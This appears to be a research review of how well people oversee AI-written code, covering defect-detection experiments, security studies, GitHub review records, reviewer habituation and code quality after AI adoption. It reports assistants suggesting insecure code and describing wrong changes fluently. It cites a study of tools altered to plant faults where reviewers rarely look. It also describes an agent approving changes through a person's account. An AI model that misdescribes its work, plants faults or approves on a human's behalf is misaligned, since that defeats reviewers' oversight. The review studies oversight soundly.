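|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add up members' charges | Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 | 6.1 min | 4.50 |
| Merge duplicate tags | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | 6 of 12 | 10.1 min | 3.83 |
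| Build a waitlist | Kept a member's first-listed request, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 6.4 min | 4.27 |
| Report machines' status | Kept the first-listed reading, not the latest | 4 of 12 | 7.9 min | 4.00 |
| Record attendance | Dropped members from their second class | 3 of 12 | 7.3 min | 4.08 |
| Merge overlapping classes | Also merged back-to-back classes | 1 of 12 | 8.7 min | 4.08 |

In the last of these tasks, the function had to merge time slots that overlapped in the same room. A class from 9:00 to 10:00 and another from 10:00 to 11:00 don't overlap, so the function should list them separately. The agent's code returned a single slot from 9:00 to 11:00 because it had one extra character, `<=` instead of `<`, which made it also merge slots when the second began exactly as the first ended.

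The faulty code goes wrong only when one class starts at the exact minute another ends, so most reasonable tests would miss the error. The code correctly merges classes that run from 9:00 to 10:30 and from 10:00 to 11:00, and it correctly keeps classes apart when there is an hour between them. A participant could try several examples, get the right answer every time and reasonably feel reassured.

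### Where the checking went wrong

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants checked the agent's work beyond the required minimum. In 23 cases this checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In 40 cases they investigated a risk specific to the task, and in 35 of those they produced evidence that could have exposed the defect. They misread that evidence in five cases, and in four they recognized the defect but failed to fix it.

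In 34 of the 43 cases where a participant missed the fault, they never had the evidence that would have revealed it. One of these participants said of the supplied tests and checks, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct." Another participant noticed that the supplied example never mixed upper and lower case, tried an input that did, and found the fault.

Participants did extra checking in about 92% of cases in the first round and 91% in the second, but the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, so counting checks would have been a misleading measure of oversight. They had become better at targeting their checks and interpreting the results. One participant, who had failed a task despite feeling sure of it, said the result made them suspect that "there might be a trap in the questions." Practice may also have helped. Most developers at work never get a prompt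 report of what they missed, so they may not improve in the same way.

Self-rated beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The trend was statistically significant, but the percentages are very imprecise because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. The less experienced participants were not correspondingly less confident.

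People who often delegated long tasks to AI agents were not detectably better or worse at catching defects than people who rarely did. This is consistent with the older finding that practice with automation doesn't eliminate complacency. It also doesn't support the idea that regular use of agents makes people careless, though a moderate effect could easily go undetected in a sample of 36.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a blatant one. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed only 1 of 11. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a failure restores people's attention and that they may lose it again after a single success.

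This explanation doesn't readily account for the drop to 9%. Participants fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before the blatant one in a round, so if the effect of the failure had simply worn off, the rate should have returned to about 39%. The group with a task in between had only six people and a different mix of tasks from the others. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for defect difficulty, but they call the result suggestive, and chance may well have exaggerated it.

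### Fast work, confident people and missed faults

People mostly missed defects when they worked quickly, averaging 5.8 minutes when they missed the defect and 10.8 minutes when they fixed it. They were almost as confident when they missed a defect as when they fixed one, with average ratings of about 4.05 and 4.25 out of 5 across the two rounds combined. Of the 43 misses with a confidence rating, 34 had a rating of 4 or 5.

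A developer who finishes a task in half the time and feels sure of the result has no reason to check it again. The tasks where she missed an error would be among those that seemed to go best.

But participants spent some of the extra time fixing the defects rather than finding them, and the logs give only a rough idea of how much. When participants fixed the defect, they spent about 62% of the time not typing, or roughly 6.7 minutes. When they missed it, they spent 43%, or roughly 2.5 minutes. So they spent most of the extra five minutes not typing. They may have been reading carefully, or waiting while the agent rewrote the code. A cleaner test would check whether the people who took longest on the tasks with correct code, where there was nothing to fix, also caught the most defects in the other tasks.

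Comparing the six tasks also complicates the link between speed and catching defects. Participants were quickest on the billing task, where they caught the most defects, and slower than average on the class schedule, where they caught almost none. Working slowly may help a person on a given task, but it doesn't help much if they never think of the right test. A company that measured care by review time would need to compare similar changes.

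Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were a better guide than their confidence to whether they had fixed a defect. The thoroughness ratings averaged 4.14 for fixed defects and 3.49 for missed ones. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves almost a full point more thorough on the one they fixed. This suggests that people had some idea of when they had checked less, but they gave the ratings after finishing, and finding a fault could itself have made them feel more thorough.

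The 39% figure is hard to generalize to ordinary work. The participants were aged 19 to 35, and most described themselves as intermediate programmers. They had no stake in the code, and one told the researchers that the tasks "felt low stakes" and so didn't seem to need much effort. Professionals responsible for a product might do better. But a third of the tasks had a silent defect and another third had an obvious one, far more than a developer would expect from a good agent today. People may look less hard for defects when they are rare.

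The experiment also had no group working without AI, so it can't show that AI made people worse at catching defects. Programmers miss faults in one another's code too, and someone writing the class schedule by hand could make the same one-character mistake. The experiment does show that people often miss silent defects in an agent's work while feeling confident. The researchers didn't ask participants how much time they thought the agent had saved them, so the experiment couldn't test whether a sense of speed contributed to the misses.

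### Confidence in a second experiment

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) found a similar mismatch between confidence and accuracy when programmers judged AI-written assertions. An assertion is a line of code that states something that must be true and raises an error if it isn't. Each of 86 Python programmers was told to assume that ten short functions were correct, then judged whether an assertion described each one accurately. Half of the assertions were wrong.

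One function had to list the elements that two lists share, in order and without repeats. For [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the right answer is [1]. The AI's assertion looked plausible but kept the repeated 1, so it would have rejected the right answer. Like the fault in the class schedule, this error shows up only on certain inputs.

Participants judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the wrong ones, about the rate expected by chance. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 for both. They accepted correct assertions more often than wrong ones, so they weren't just guessing, but their approval was weak evidence that an assertion was correct. If half the assertions were correct, an accepted one would be correct only about 59% of the time.

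About four in five of the assertions came with a plain-English comment explaining what they did. Comments did not improve accuracy overall. People were less accurate with misleading or incomplete comments than with good ones, and more confident than with no comment (4.25 compared with 3.99). This is worrying for code review because agents usually describe their own changes fluently, and a reviewer may feel better informed after reading a wrong description.

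The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now very old models. Their age matters less than it would in a test of AI, because the experiment tested whether people would notice wrong assertions, and the researchers chose half of the assertions to be wrong. Newer models make fewer mistakes of this kind, but their mistakes may be no easier to notice.

### What people learn when AI writes the code

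If programming skill helps people catch faults, it matters whether they still acquire that skill when AI does the programming. To test this, Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 developers to do two tasks with Trio, a Python library (a package of ready-made code) that none of them had used before. Trio helps a program do several things at once, such as running a timer while it fetches data. Half of the developers, chosen at random, could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and would write the full solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

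According to Anthropic's summary of the experiment, the developers with AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance. They scored 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those without AI. The gap was largest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors.

AI may have saved more time than this suggests. Everyone had at most 35 minutes, and four of the 26 developers without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished it. In an earlier pilot with 20 people, those with AI were significantly faster, and they trailed the others on the quiz by more than in the main experiment. Many of those without AI had lost time on ordinary Python syntax, so the researchers added syntax hints to the main experiment.

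Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the developers with AI by how they had used it:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to debug or verify code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
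| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The 12 people in the bottom three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the developers without AI. The 12 in the top three rows averaged 33% and were no faster, taking about 24 minutes on average, compared with about 23 for those in the bottom three. Only the four who handed everything to the assistant were clearly quick. Those who kept asking it to fix or check their code were the slowest of all and learned the least.

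The developers chose how to use the assistant, so the table can't show that asking for explanations caused the better scores. People who ask about concepts may already be stronger programmers or more curious. The groups are also very small. The randomized comparison does show that having the assistant reduced learning on average.

Developers without AI probably learned more about errors because they ran into more of them, a median of three compared with one. A typical mistake in Trio is to leave out the word `await`. A line that should pause the program for a second then doesn't pause it at all, though it looks almost the same as the correct line. A developer who has spent ten minutes tracking down this mistake will probably look for it when she reviews an agent's code. If she has only seen the assistant's working version, she may not know that the word matters, and could approve a faulty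 change even after reading every line.

Not all the participants who missed the fault in the class schedule were in a hurry, and many needed a better idea of what to test. People who no longer do the work themselves lose the practice that teaches them this, as Bainbridge argued about plant operators. Telling reviewers to spend longer can't replace that practice.

The developers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment seem to have partly noticed that using AI reduced their learning. Those without AI correctly reported learning more. Several who had used AI said afterwards that they wished they had paid more attention, and described feeling "lazy" or having gaps in their understanding. This is some evidence that people can tell when AI has left them knowing less, but judging whether a particular piece of code is correct is a different task.

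Other experiments on learning disagree about the average effect. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes one by Contractor and Reyes in which 211 people took supervised tests. Those who had been given an assistant later scored 0.27 standard deviations higher without it, and most of the gain lasted a week. The people who gained had mainly used the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had it. A set of trials with 1,222 participants found that AI harmed later unaided work on average, mostly among people who had asked for solutions rather than hints. Both results are consistent with the idea that how people use AI matters a great deal, but participants chose how to use it in these experiments too.

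Shen and Tamkin measured learning within about an hour, with a quiz that only approximates reviewing real code. More than half of the participants had at least seven years of coding experience, although Anthropic calls them "mostly junior", so the result concerns people learning a new tool more than people learning to program. Today's agents require less of their users than the chat assistant in the experiment did, and the researchers expect them to harm learning more. That seems likely for people who read nothing the agent writes, but an agent can also explain its code on request, and nobody in this experiment used one.

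### Security and overconfidence since 2022

Security faults are usually silent defects, because the program does what its user wants until an attacker finds the fault. Well before coding agents existed, researchers were therefore testing whether AI makes programmers overconfident about security.

The best-known result comes from Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*. They gave 47 people, mostly students, five programming tasks that each involved a security risk. They randomly chose 33 participants to have access to an assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, while the other 14 worked without it. Those with access wrote secure code less often on four of the five tasks.

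In one task, participants had to add a student's name and age to a database. Pasting the name straight into a database command is unsafe because an attacker can type a command instead of a name. Twelve of the 33 people with AI left this flaw in their code, compared with one of the 14 without AI. The assistant often suggested the unsafe version, which works correctly for ordinary names.

On every task, people with AI were on average more confident than people without it that their code was secure. Among those with AI, the ones who wrote insecure code trusted the assistant more. On a task about restricting access to files, they rated their trust at 4.0 on average, compared with 1.5 for those who wrote secure code. One participant, unsure about an encryption key, said, "I will test this later but I'll trust my AI for now."

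This combination of worse work and more confidence in it is worrying. But the group without AI was very small, and when the researchers combined all the tasks and adjusted for experience, the difference in security narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Other early experiments were less alarming. Sandoval and colleagues studied 58 students and found that AI raised the rate of serious security bugs by no more than 10%. Asare and colleagues studied 25 participants and found that GitHub Copilot improved security on the harder of two problems.

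A study of newer tools did not reproduce the harm. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) assigned 159 developers, most of them freelancers, to build part of a small website with no AI, with the free version of Google's Gemini or with the paid version. Working solutions scored an average of 1.81 out of 5 for security without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini, but the differences were not statistically significant after adjustment for experience and other factors.

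The database vulnerability that was so common among Perry's AI users appeared in 21% of the solutions written without AI, 7% of those written with free Gemini and 14% of those written with the paid version. Unsafe password storage fell from 40% without AI to about 19% with it. But nearly everyone, with or without AI, failed to protect the site against forged requests, in which another website tricks a user's browser into taking an action. More experienced programmers wrote more secure code.

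This experiment found no loss of security and no speedup, as the three groups did not differ significantly in how long they took. It is only partial evidence about oversight, because a better assistant can make up for a less careful user. If Gemini suggested safe password storage by default, the score would rise even if nobody read the code. Jost and colleagues asked people how much they trusted Gemini and how capable they felt at security in general, which is not the same as asking whether they believed the website they had just built was secure.

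For *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) had 44 professional developers do one task with Copilot, running on GPT-4o, and a different one without it. One task was to set up an encrypted connection to a server. A developer can make the connection work by having the program accept any server's certificate, the digital document meant to prove the server's identity. The data is then encrypted, but an attacker can pose as the server and read it.

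In one study, Copilot helped developers write code that worked, but it didn't significantly improve security. All the developers knew that the researchers would assess security, but only two explicitly mentioned it in their requests to Copilot. Many did not realize their finished code was insecure. When the researchers later asked Copilot directly for secure code, it avoided only some of the mistakes. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) similarly found, through interviews and coding sessions with 15 professional engineers, that assistants left out security measures unless someone asked for them.

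Overconfidence therefore seems to have persisted with newer tools more than the extra security holes have. It is less clear that AI causes the overconfidence, because developers misused these same security functions long before they had AI, and someone who doesn't know that certificates need checking will be confident with or without it.

Both of the newer experiments used assistants well behind today's agents, which can test their own work and often catch such mistakes before a person sees them. The faults in these experiments were also accidental. Jost and colleagues describe an experiment on deliberate faults, in which Oh and colleagues had 30 professional developers work with AI tools, some of which had been altered to suggest insecure code. Developers with the altered tools were more likely to write insecure programs. Someone who plants a fault on purpose can put it where reviewers rarely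 look, so people who miss a misplaced `<=` are unlikely to be a dependable defense against sabotage.

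## Records of how reviewers treat AI-written code

Nobody plants faults in ordinary work, so researchers studying how people review AI-written code on the job mostly count approvals and comments. GitHub keeps these records for millions of pull requests, which lets researchers follow hundreds of reviewers for months. Several studies of these records find that people comment less than they used to, either per review or per line of code, but it is harder to tell whether they also check less.

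### Reviewers who approved more with experience

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu and colleagues asked whether people become more lenient toward coding agents as they review more of the agents' work. They used records of pull requests that agents submitted to fairly popular GitHub projects between January and July 2025. They studied the 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of these pull requests, for a total of 11,429 reviews.

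A GitHub reviewer can submit a review as an approval, a request for changes or a comment, and one pull request can have several reviews. Yu and colleagues compared each person's early reviews with their late ones. They also sorted all the reviews into ten groups by the reviewer's experience at the time, and compared the group with the least experience to the group with the most.

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Comparison |
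|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 30.1% | 36.8% | Early and late halves |
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% | First and last tenths |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% | First and last tenths |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 | First and last tenths |
| Median wait for a review | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours | Early and late halves |

Inline comments are attached to a particular line of code. They fell by 22%, and the number of words per review fell by 28%.

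The smaller rise in approvals, 6.7 percentage points, is the more reliable figure because it hardly changes when every reviewer counts equally. By contrast, a few very active reviewers can dominate the ten groups (52 of the 400 wrote at least 50 reviews each). About half of the reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving and the rest stayed the same.

These percentages are shares of reviews, not of pull requests, so the approval rate can rise even if reviewers approve the same pull requests as before. Suppose a reviewer used to leave two reviews with comments on each of an agent's pull requests before approving it, and now leaves one. Her approval rate rises from 33% to 50%, although she still approves every pull request in the end. She may have become less careful, or the agent may need less correction.

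The reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most (a correlation of −0.56). Yu and colleagues put some weight on this, but reviewers mostly comment when they are not yet ready to approve, so one would expect comments to fall as approvals rise, whatever the cause.

### What the controls rule out

To test whether these reviewers were becoming more lenient about everything, Yu and colleagues collected 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests from the same projects. In January 2025, the approval rate was 37.8% for human-written changes and 30.7% for agents' changes. By June, the rate for human-written changes had fallen to 29.1%, about ten points below the rate for agents' changes. General leniency therefore can't explain the rise in approvals of agents' changes. Overload doesn't explain it well either, since it should have affected human-written code too.

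The agents' pull requests didn't get shorter over the period, so reviewers were not approving more just because there was less to read. Length is only a rough guide to difficulty, though. A two-line change to how a program checks passwords can need more thought than 300 lines of documentation.

Yu and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of a reviewer's experience from that of the date. If agents were improving month by month, the date should predict approval better than the number of reviews a person had done. They fitted a separate model for each of 343 reviewers and found that experience predicted approval while the date contributed little. But each reviewer's experience rises with the date, and the typical reviewer had only 17 reviews, so these models can hardly separate the two effects.

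The last check covers people who had reviewed code from more than one agent. Their approval rates rose by about nine points for each of GitHub Copilot, Devin and OpenAI's Codex. Yu and colleagues interpret the similar increases as a sign that the reviewers had changed, rather than one agent's code. Improvements in all three agents could also explain the pattern, and their makers did update them during 2025. Among all 400 reviewers, only the increase for Copilot is clearly different from zero.

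These controls can't exclude the possibility that reviewers approve more agent-written code because they have become better at using agents. The person reviewing an agent's work is often the person who asked for it. In the records that Agarwal and colleagues analyzed, the developer who started the agent was the only human to examine 40% of the agent-written changes in an average project. With practice, such a developer learns which jobs to give the agent and how to describe them, and gets better code back. Her approval rate would then rise with experience regardless of the date, but only for agent-written code. Yu and colleagues found this pattern, and under this explanation the reduction in checking would be justified.

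The longer wait for a review is just as ambiguous. Yu and colleagues suggest that reviewers left changes in a queue for longer and then spent less time inspecting them. The wait runs from the opening of the pull request to the submission of the review, so it includes nights, weekends and other work. A growing queue is a reasonable guess, but nobody measured how long the reviewers spent looking at the code.

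The study's main gap is still that it doesn't measure code quality directly. Experts could do this by re-examining a random sample of early and late approvals without knowing which were which. Until then, the study is good evidence that reviewers' behavior changed but weak evidence that their oversight got worse.

Agarwal and colleagues found an opposite trend, with a shrinking share of agents' changes going unreviewed, but both findings could be true. Yu and colleagues' sample contains only changes that somebody reviewed, so it could not show that trend. Projects may have stopped accepting agents' work unread, while the people who regularly read it became quicker to approve it. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) compared agents' pull requests quarter by quarter and found that the amount of discussion and the time to merge both stayed largely stable, which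 is some evidence against a general, steady decline.

### Fewer comments per line in AI projects

Bodkin and colleagues studied people who build AI, whose oversight matters most here, by analyzing the public code of 224 organizations with prominent AI projects. They compared the first three months of 2024, before coding agents were in common use, with October 2025 to June 2026.

Output rose a great deal. The median regular contributor submitted about 6,300 lines of code in the first quarter of 2024 and 17,700 in the second quarter of 2026, an increase of 183%. (Changed and deleted lines count too.)

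Human reviewers' comments did not keep pace with the amount of code. In early 2024, reviewers wrote about four inline comments per thousand lines in the changes they reviewed. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 36% of that level for changes with visible signs of AI use and 46% for other changes. The second group probably also contains a lot of AI-written code, because Bodkin and colleagues could detect AI only where a tool had left a mark, such as a signature or a recognizable branch name. They found such marks on 17% of pull requests by the end of the period and describe this as a minimum.

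The share of changes that got any human review fell much less. Someone other than the author reviewed close to 80% of changes without signs of AI throughout, and the share was typically eight percentage points lower for changes with signs of AI. But this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted projects by their number of regular contributors instead of their number of pull requests. Some projects merge a lot of AI-written code with little review, which lowers the average across all pull requests.

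A clearer exception is a group of 42 accounts that Bodkin and colleagues set aside, each of which had merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter, a pace that suggests automation. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 but only 20% in June 2026, while the accounts' share of all merged changes rose from 5% to 15%. With these accounts included, overall review coverage fell from 76% to 68% over the same period. Part of this drop comes from new projects entering the data, since coverage for these accounts was 44% in June 2026 among projects that were active throughout. The researchers also did not check how much of these accounts' code AI had written.

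### How much of the drop is dilution

A fall of more than half in comments per line may mostly reflect the growth in code rather than a collapse in reviewers' attention. If the amount of code grows to 2.83 times what it was and reviewers write the same total number of comments, comments per line fall to 1 ÷ 2.83, or 35% of the old rate. This is slightly lower than either of the rates that Bodkin and colleagues observed, so the growth in code alone could account for the whole drop.

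However, the calculation mixes two populations. The growth figure covers everything that 337 regular contributors submitted, while the comment rates cover merged and reviewed changes from everyone except the 42 high-volume accounts. The number of people and projects also grew, so there is no reason to expect the total number of comments to have stayed constant.

Bodkin and colleagues published monthly figures that allow a closer check. In the table, "project members" are people who have a formal role in a project and submitted code during the quarter.

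| | January–March 2024 | April–June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines in reviewed changes | 13.6 million | 59.2 million | × 4.4 |
| Inline comments by people | about 54,000 | about 108,000 | × 2.0 |
| Comments per thousand lines | 4.0 | 1.8 | × 0.46 |
| Active project members | 1,432 | 3,526 | × 2.5 |

People wrote twice as many comments as before, but there was more than four times as much code. Per project member who submitted code, the amount of code rose by 77% and the number of comments fell by 19%. If each member had kept commenting as much as in early 2024, comments per line would have fallen to 57% of their earlier level, but they fell to 46%. Growth in code per member therefore accounts for most of the drop, and a modest fall in comments per member accounts for the rest. This estimate is rough because Bodkin and colleagues did not count reviewers, so it uses the number of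 members who submitted code instead.

The pattern is similar for whole changes. The average reviewed change received about 1.45 inline comments in early 2024 and 1.1 in June 2026, whether or not it showed signs of AI. Over the same period, the average length rose from about 370 lines to 600 for changes without signs of AI and 770 for changes with them. Changes with signs of AI received fewer comments per line only because they were longer.

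Longer changes may not need proportionally more comments. The line counts include automatically generated files, and agents tend to write verbose code. If an agent adds 200 lines of routine tests, a careful reviewer might read them all and have no comments, but a reviewer who scrolled past them would also leave none.

Habituation may still account for some of the fall in comments per person. It would be hard to detect in these records because it should affect reviews of agents' code more than reviews of human-written code, and the researchers couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of code apart. Better code could also account for some of the fall.

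### Review at a company that doubled its output

Public projects gain and lose contributors all the time, so it is useful to study a single company as well. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), He, Agarwal and colleagues followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Ten months later, they had nearly reached that target. The researchers attribute the increase largely to AI rather than to longer hours or smaller changes, but they can't be sure of the exact size of AI's effect because developers chose when and how much to use it.

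Each reviewer came to handle about twice as many pull requests. The share reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share examined by an automated reviewer rose from about 19% to 84%. The number of reviews with comments stayed flat, while approvals without comments roughly doubled.

This pattern roughly fits dilution. People seem to have had a fixed amount of written feedback to give, and they approved the additional changes without comment or left them to the automated reviewers. But the same pattern would appear if the automated reviewers were catching the problems that people used to comment on. The company did not have to undo merged changes more often than before, so the extra approvals are less likely to have been reckless.

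The company had chosen to measure success by merged pull requests, and by that count the plan worked. He and colleagues point out that the count reflected the speedup but not the shift in who was reviewing the code. In this case, nobody had to misjudge their own speed for the change in oversight to go unnoticed, because an accurate count of output was enough to draw attention away from it.

### What reviewers say about the extra work

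Reviewers confirm that they have more to read. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, most of whom had reviewed more than 20 AI-written pull requests. Since such pull requests became common, 78% had seen an increase in the number they needed to review, and 58% called the increase moderate or significant. Participants in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) also reported spending more time on review and wanted their employers to set aside more resources for it.

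Accounts of how reviewers cope with the load are less consistent. The blog posts and forum threads that Agarwal and colleagues collected include many descriptions of careless review. One writer says that an engineer with 200 AI-written pull requests to review in a few weeks is "skimming, not reading." Another warns that reviewers will burn out or "start rubber-stamping reviews." A third complains that senior developers approve code that "looks idiomatic but hides subtle bugs." Several writers find reading AI's code more tiring than writing their own. Agarwal and colleagues propose that a heavy load harms review partly by reducing reviewers' motivation to do it well.

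Yet some people in the same collection had become more suspicious. One compared agents to an overconfident junior developer and wrote, "I read every line like it's a puzzle."

Rahman and colleagues surveyed people about how their reviewing had changed. Of the 200 who gave a substantive answer, 62.5% reported deeper checks, such as running the code themselves or testing unusual cases. Participants also said they would ask more questions about AI's work. If a refactor, which reorganizes code without changing what it does, passed the automatic tests, 52% said they would probably accept a human's version without further explanation, but only 20% said the same of an AI's. The survey always asked about the human version first, which may have exaggerated the difference.

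In 45% of the substantive answers, people also described limiting how much they took on, through measures such as demanding smaller changes, rejecting submissions that arrived without evidence of testing, or pausing a review until the author supplied what was missing. These measures protect the quality of review without requiring anyone to read faster. They are probably easier for an open-source maintainer, who can reject a stranger's submission, than for an employee whose manager wants the change merged quickly.

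The two sources may disagree partly because many of the stories of skimming are about other reviewers, whereas the survey asked people about themselves. People notice carelessness more easily in a colleague and are more comfortable reporting it. Each source also has its own bias. People who write blog posts about code review may be selling a review tool or reacting to a recent bad experience, and people who volunteer for a long survey about it are probably more conscientious than average.

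Even if the survey answers are accurate, they describe only perceived oversight and some of the behavior behind it. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants did extra checks but still missed most of the silent defects.

### What comments and approvals leave out

Reviewers can check AI-written code more carefully and still comment on it less. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), which appears to draw on the same survey, 239 respondents ranked eight review activities by time spent. For AI-written changes, running the code moved up by about one place on average, and writing feedback moved down by nearly as much. The rankings are relative, so they don't show that anyone spent more time in total, but they give a reason to expect fewer comments from people who are taking more care. One of Rahman and colleagues' participants had "stopped writing long educational comments" on changes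 that looked like unedited AI output. A human author might learn from such a comment, so there is less point in writing one for an agent.

Some comments are instructions rather than evaluations. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) classified comments from the same collection of pull requests that Yu and colleagues used. Of the comments people wrote on agents' changes, 28% were instructions to an AI tool, such as to fix a failing test. On human-written changes in projects that had both kinds of change, the figure was under 2%. If agents come to need fewer instructions, people will write fewer comments on their work, even if they examine it just as closely.

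Careful reading may also leave no record. Duma and colleagues found that 61% of agents' pull requests had no recorded review and only 16% had any visible human participation. These low rates seem to come more from which projects use agents than from how people treat AI-written code. In projects with both agent-written and human-written pull requests, people visibly took part in about 30% of the ag
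-written ones and 31% of the human-written ones.

Recorded human involvement also varies widely by agent. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reports a manual inspection of 364 merged pull requests by agents, 79% of which showed no reviewer edits and no reviewer feedback that led to revisions. Signs of human involvement appeared in 29 of Copilot's 49 pull requests but in only one of Codex's 167. This is more plausibly because Codex users often ask for corrections before they open the pull request, where GitHub doesn't record them, than because people are that much more careless with Codex.

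Researchers also have to decide who counts as a reviewer. When Agarwal and colleagues counted the developer who started the agent as the author, the average project had independent review for about 25% of its agent-written changes and 48% of its human-written ones. Counting the agent as the author makes that developer an independent reviewer, which raises the agent figure to about 66% from the same records. The lower figure seems fairer when the developer specified the work in detail and has an interest in seeing it finished, and the higher one when the developer typed one sentence and then read the result without preconceptions.

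The same records contain one sign that people chose sensibly which changes to review. Among projects that merged some changes with no human review, people skipped review for 69% of agents' changes to tests but only 25% of their bug fixes. Habituation would be less likely than deliberate choice to produce this difference. But changes to tests are not always low-risk, because a bad test can let later faults through.

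Approvals depend on a project's rules as well as reviewers' opinions of the code. In one project covered by *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), only 17 of 162 human-written pull requests were approved by someone other than the author, but 152 were merged, mostly by the people who wrote them. An agent usually needs a person to approve or merge its work. A low approval rate for human-written code may therefore mean that the developers didn't need approval, which complicates Yu and colleagues' comparison of human-written and agent-written code. In another project, an agent's pull request to delete two lines stalled without approval. Four weeks later, a developer proposed the same deletion, and a colleague approved it within seven minutes.

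An approval from a person's account doesn't always come from a person. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes reviewing practice at a London financial software startup where Manji is technical lead. From October 3, 2026, the company's rules required someone other than the author to approve every change to the main code. By October 16, people and agents had merged 263 changes under this rule, not counting routine updates by bots. For 71 of them, a coding agent had submitted the only approval through Manji's account. Sometimes the agent was passing on Manji's decision, and sometimes Manji had left the decision to the agent, but neither Manji nor GitHub recorded which. Anyone who repeated the habituation study on records like these would count all of those approvals as human reviews.

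## Code quality and reliability after AI adoption

Weaker review does harm only if more faults get through, so researchers also study code after it is merged. Nobody has a full count of the defects that reviewers miss, so researchers use substitutes such as warnings from automated tools, later bug fixes, failed tests and reported incidents. These substitutes measure different things, which explains a good part of the disagreement over whether AI has made software worse.

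### Projects before and after they adopted AI

The strongest designs compare projects that adopted an AI tool with similar projects that didn't. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) does this for Cursor, the AI code editor that most of METR's developers used. It matches 806 GitHub projects that adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025 with 1,380 projects that had been developing in a similar way but didn't adopt it.

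The method is called *difference-in-differences*. Suppose warnings rise from 100 to 150 after a project adopts Cursor, and from 100 to 115 over the same months in a matched project that did not adopt it. The adopter would presumably have reached 115 without Cursor, so the estimated effect is the increase from 115 to 150, or about 30%.

The warnings come from static analysis, in which a program inspects code without running it and flags patterns that often cause problems. The researchers also measured cognitive complexity, a score for how hard code is to follow, which rises when, for example, one condition is nested inside another.

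In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines as they otherwise would have, but the gain disappeared after two months. Warnings and complexity rose and stayed higher. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) then applied the same method to coding agents, separating projects where agents were the first visible AI tool from projects that already used an AI editor.

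| Average effect | Cursor | Agents as first AI tool | Agents after an AI editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopting projects | 806 | 401 | 117 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +3%* | +36% | +3%* |
| Lines added | +29% | +77% | −6%* |
| Static-analysis warnings | +30% | +18% | +19%* |
| Cognitive complexity | +42% | +35% | +43% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7%* | +8%* | −1%* |

(An asterisk marks results that are not statistically significant.)

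More code normally brings more warnings, even if each line is as good as before. In a second model, He and colleagues estimated how a project's size, output and quality affect one another from month to month. Growth in the codebase explained most of the rise in warnings, and Cursor had no significant effect beyond that. But complexity was still about 9% higher than in comparable projects without Cursor. A rate can improve while the total gets worse, as with escaped defects, so *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (2026), a study of 151 Java projects, recommends reporting raw counts as well as rates.

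Complexity rose by 43% in the projects in the last column of the table. Size can't explain this rise, because those projects were adding no more code than expected. But their complexity was already unusually high two months before the first agent-written pull request, so something other than agents may have caused part of the rise.

The averages also hide large differences between teams. In *A Few Pages of Markdown*, Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the data on agents by whether a project's files included instructions for AI tools, such as a page of coding rules. Where agents were the first AI tool, complexity rose 53% in projects without instructions and 27% in projects with them, although lines added rose more in the second group.

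The researchers don't claim that the instructions caused the gap. The projects that had them were also more popular, and may have used better models or had stricter code review. If stricter review was the cause, the gap would roughly measure how much it helps, but these data can't show whether it was.

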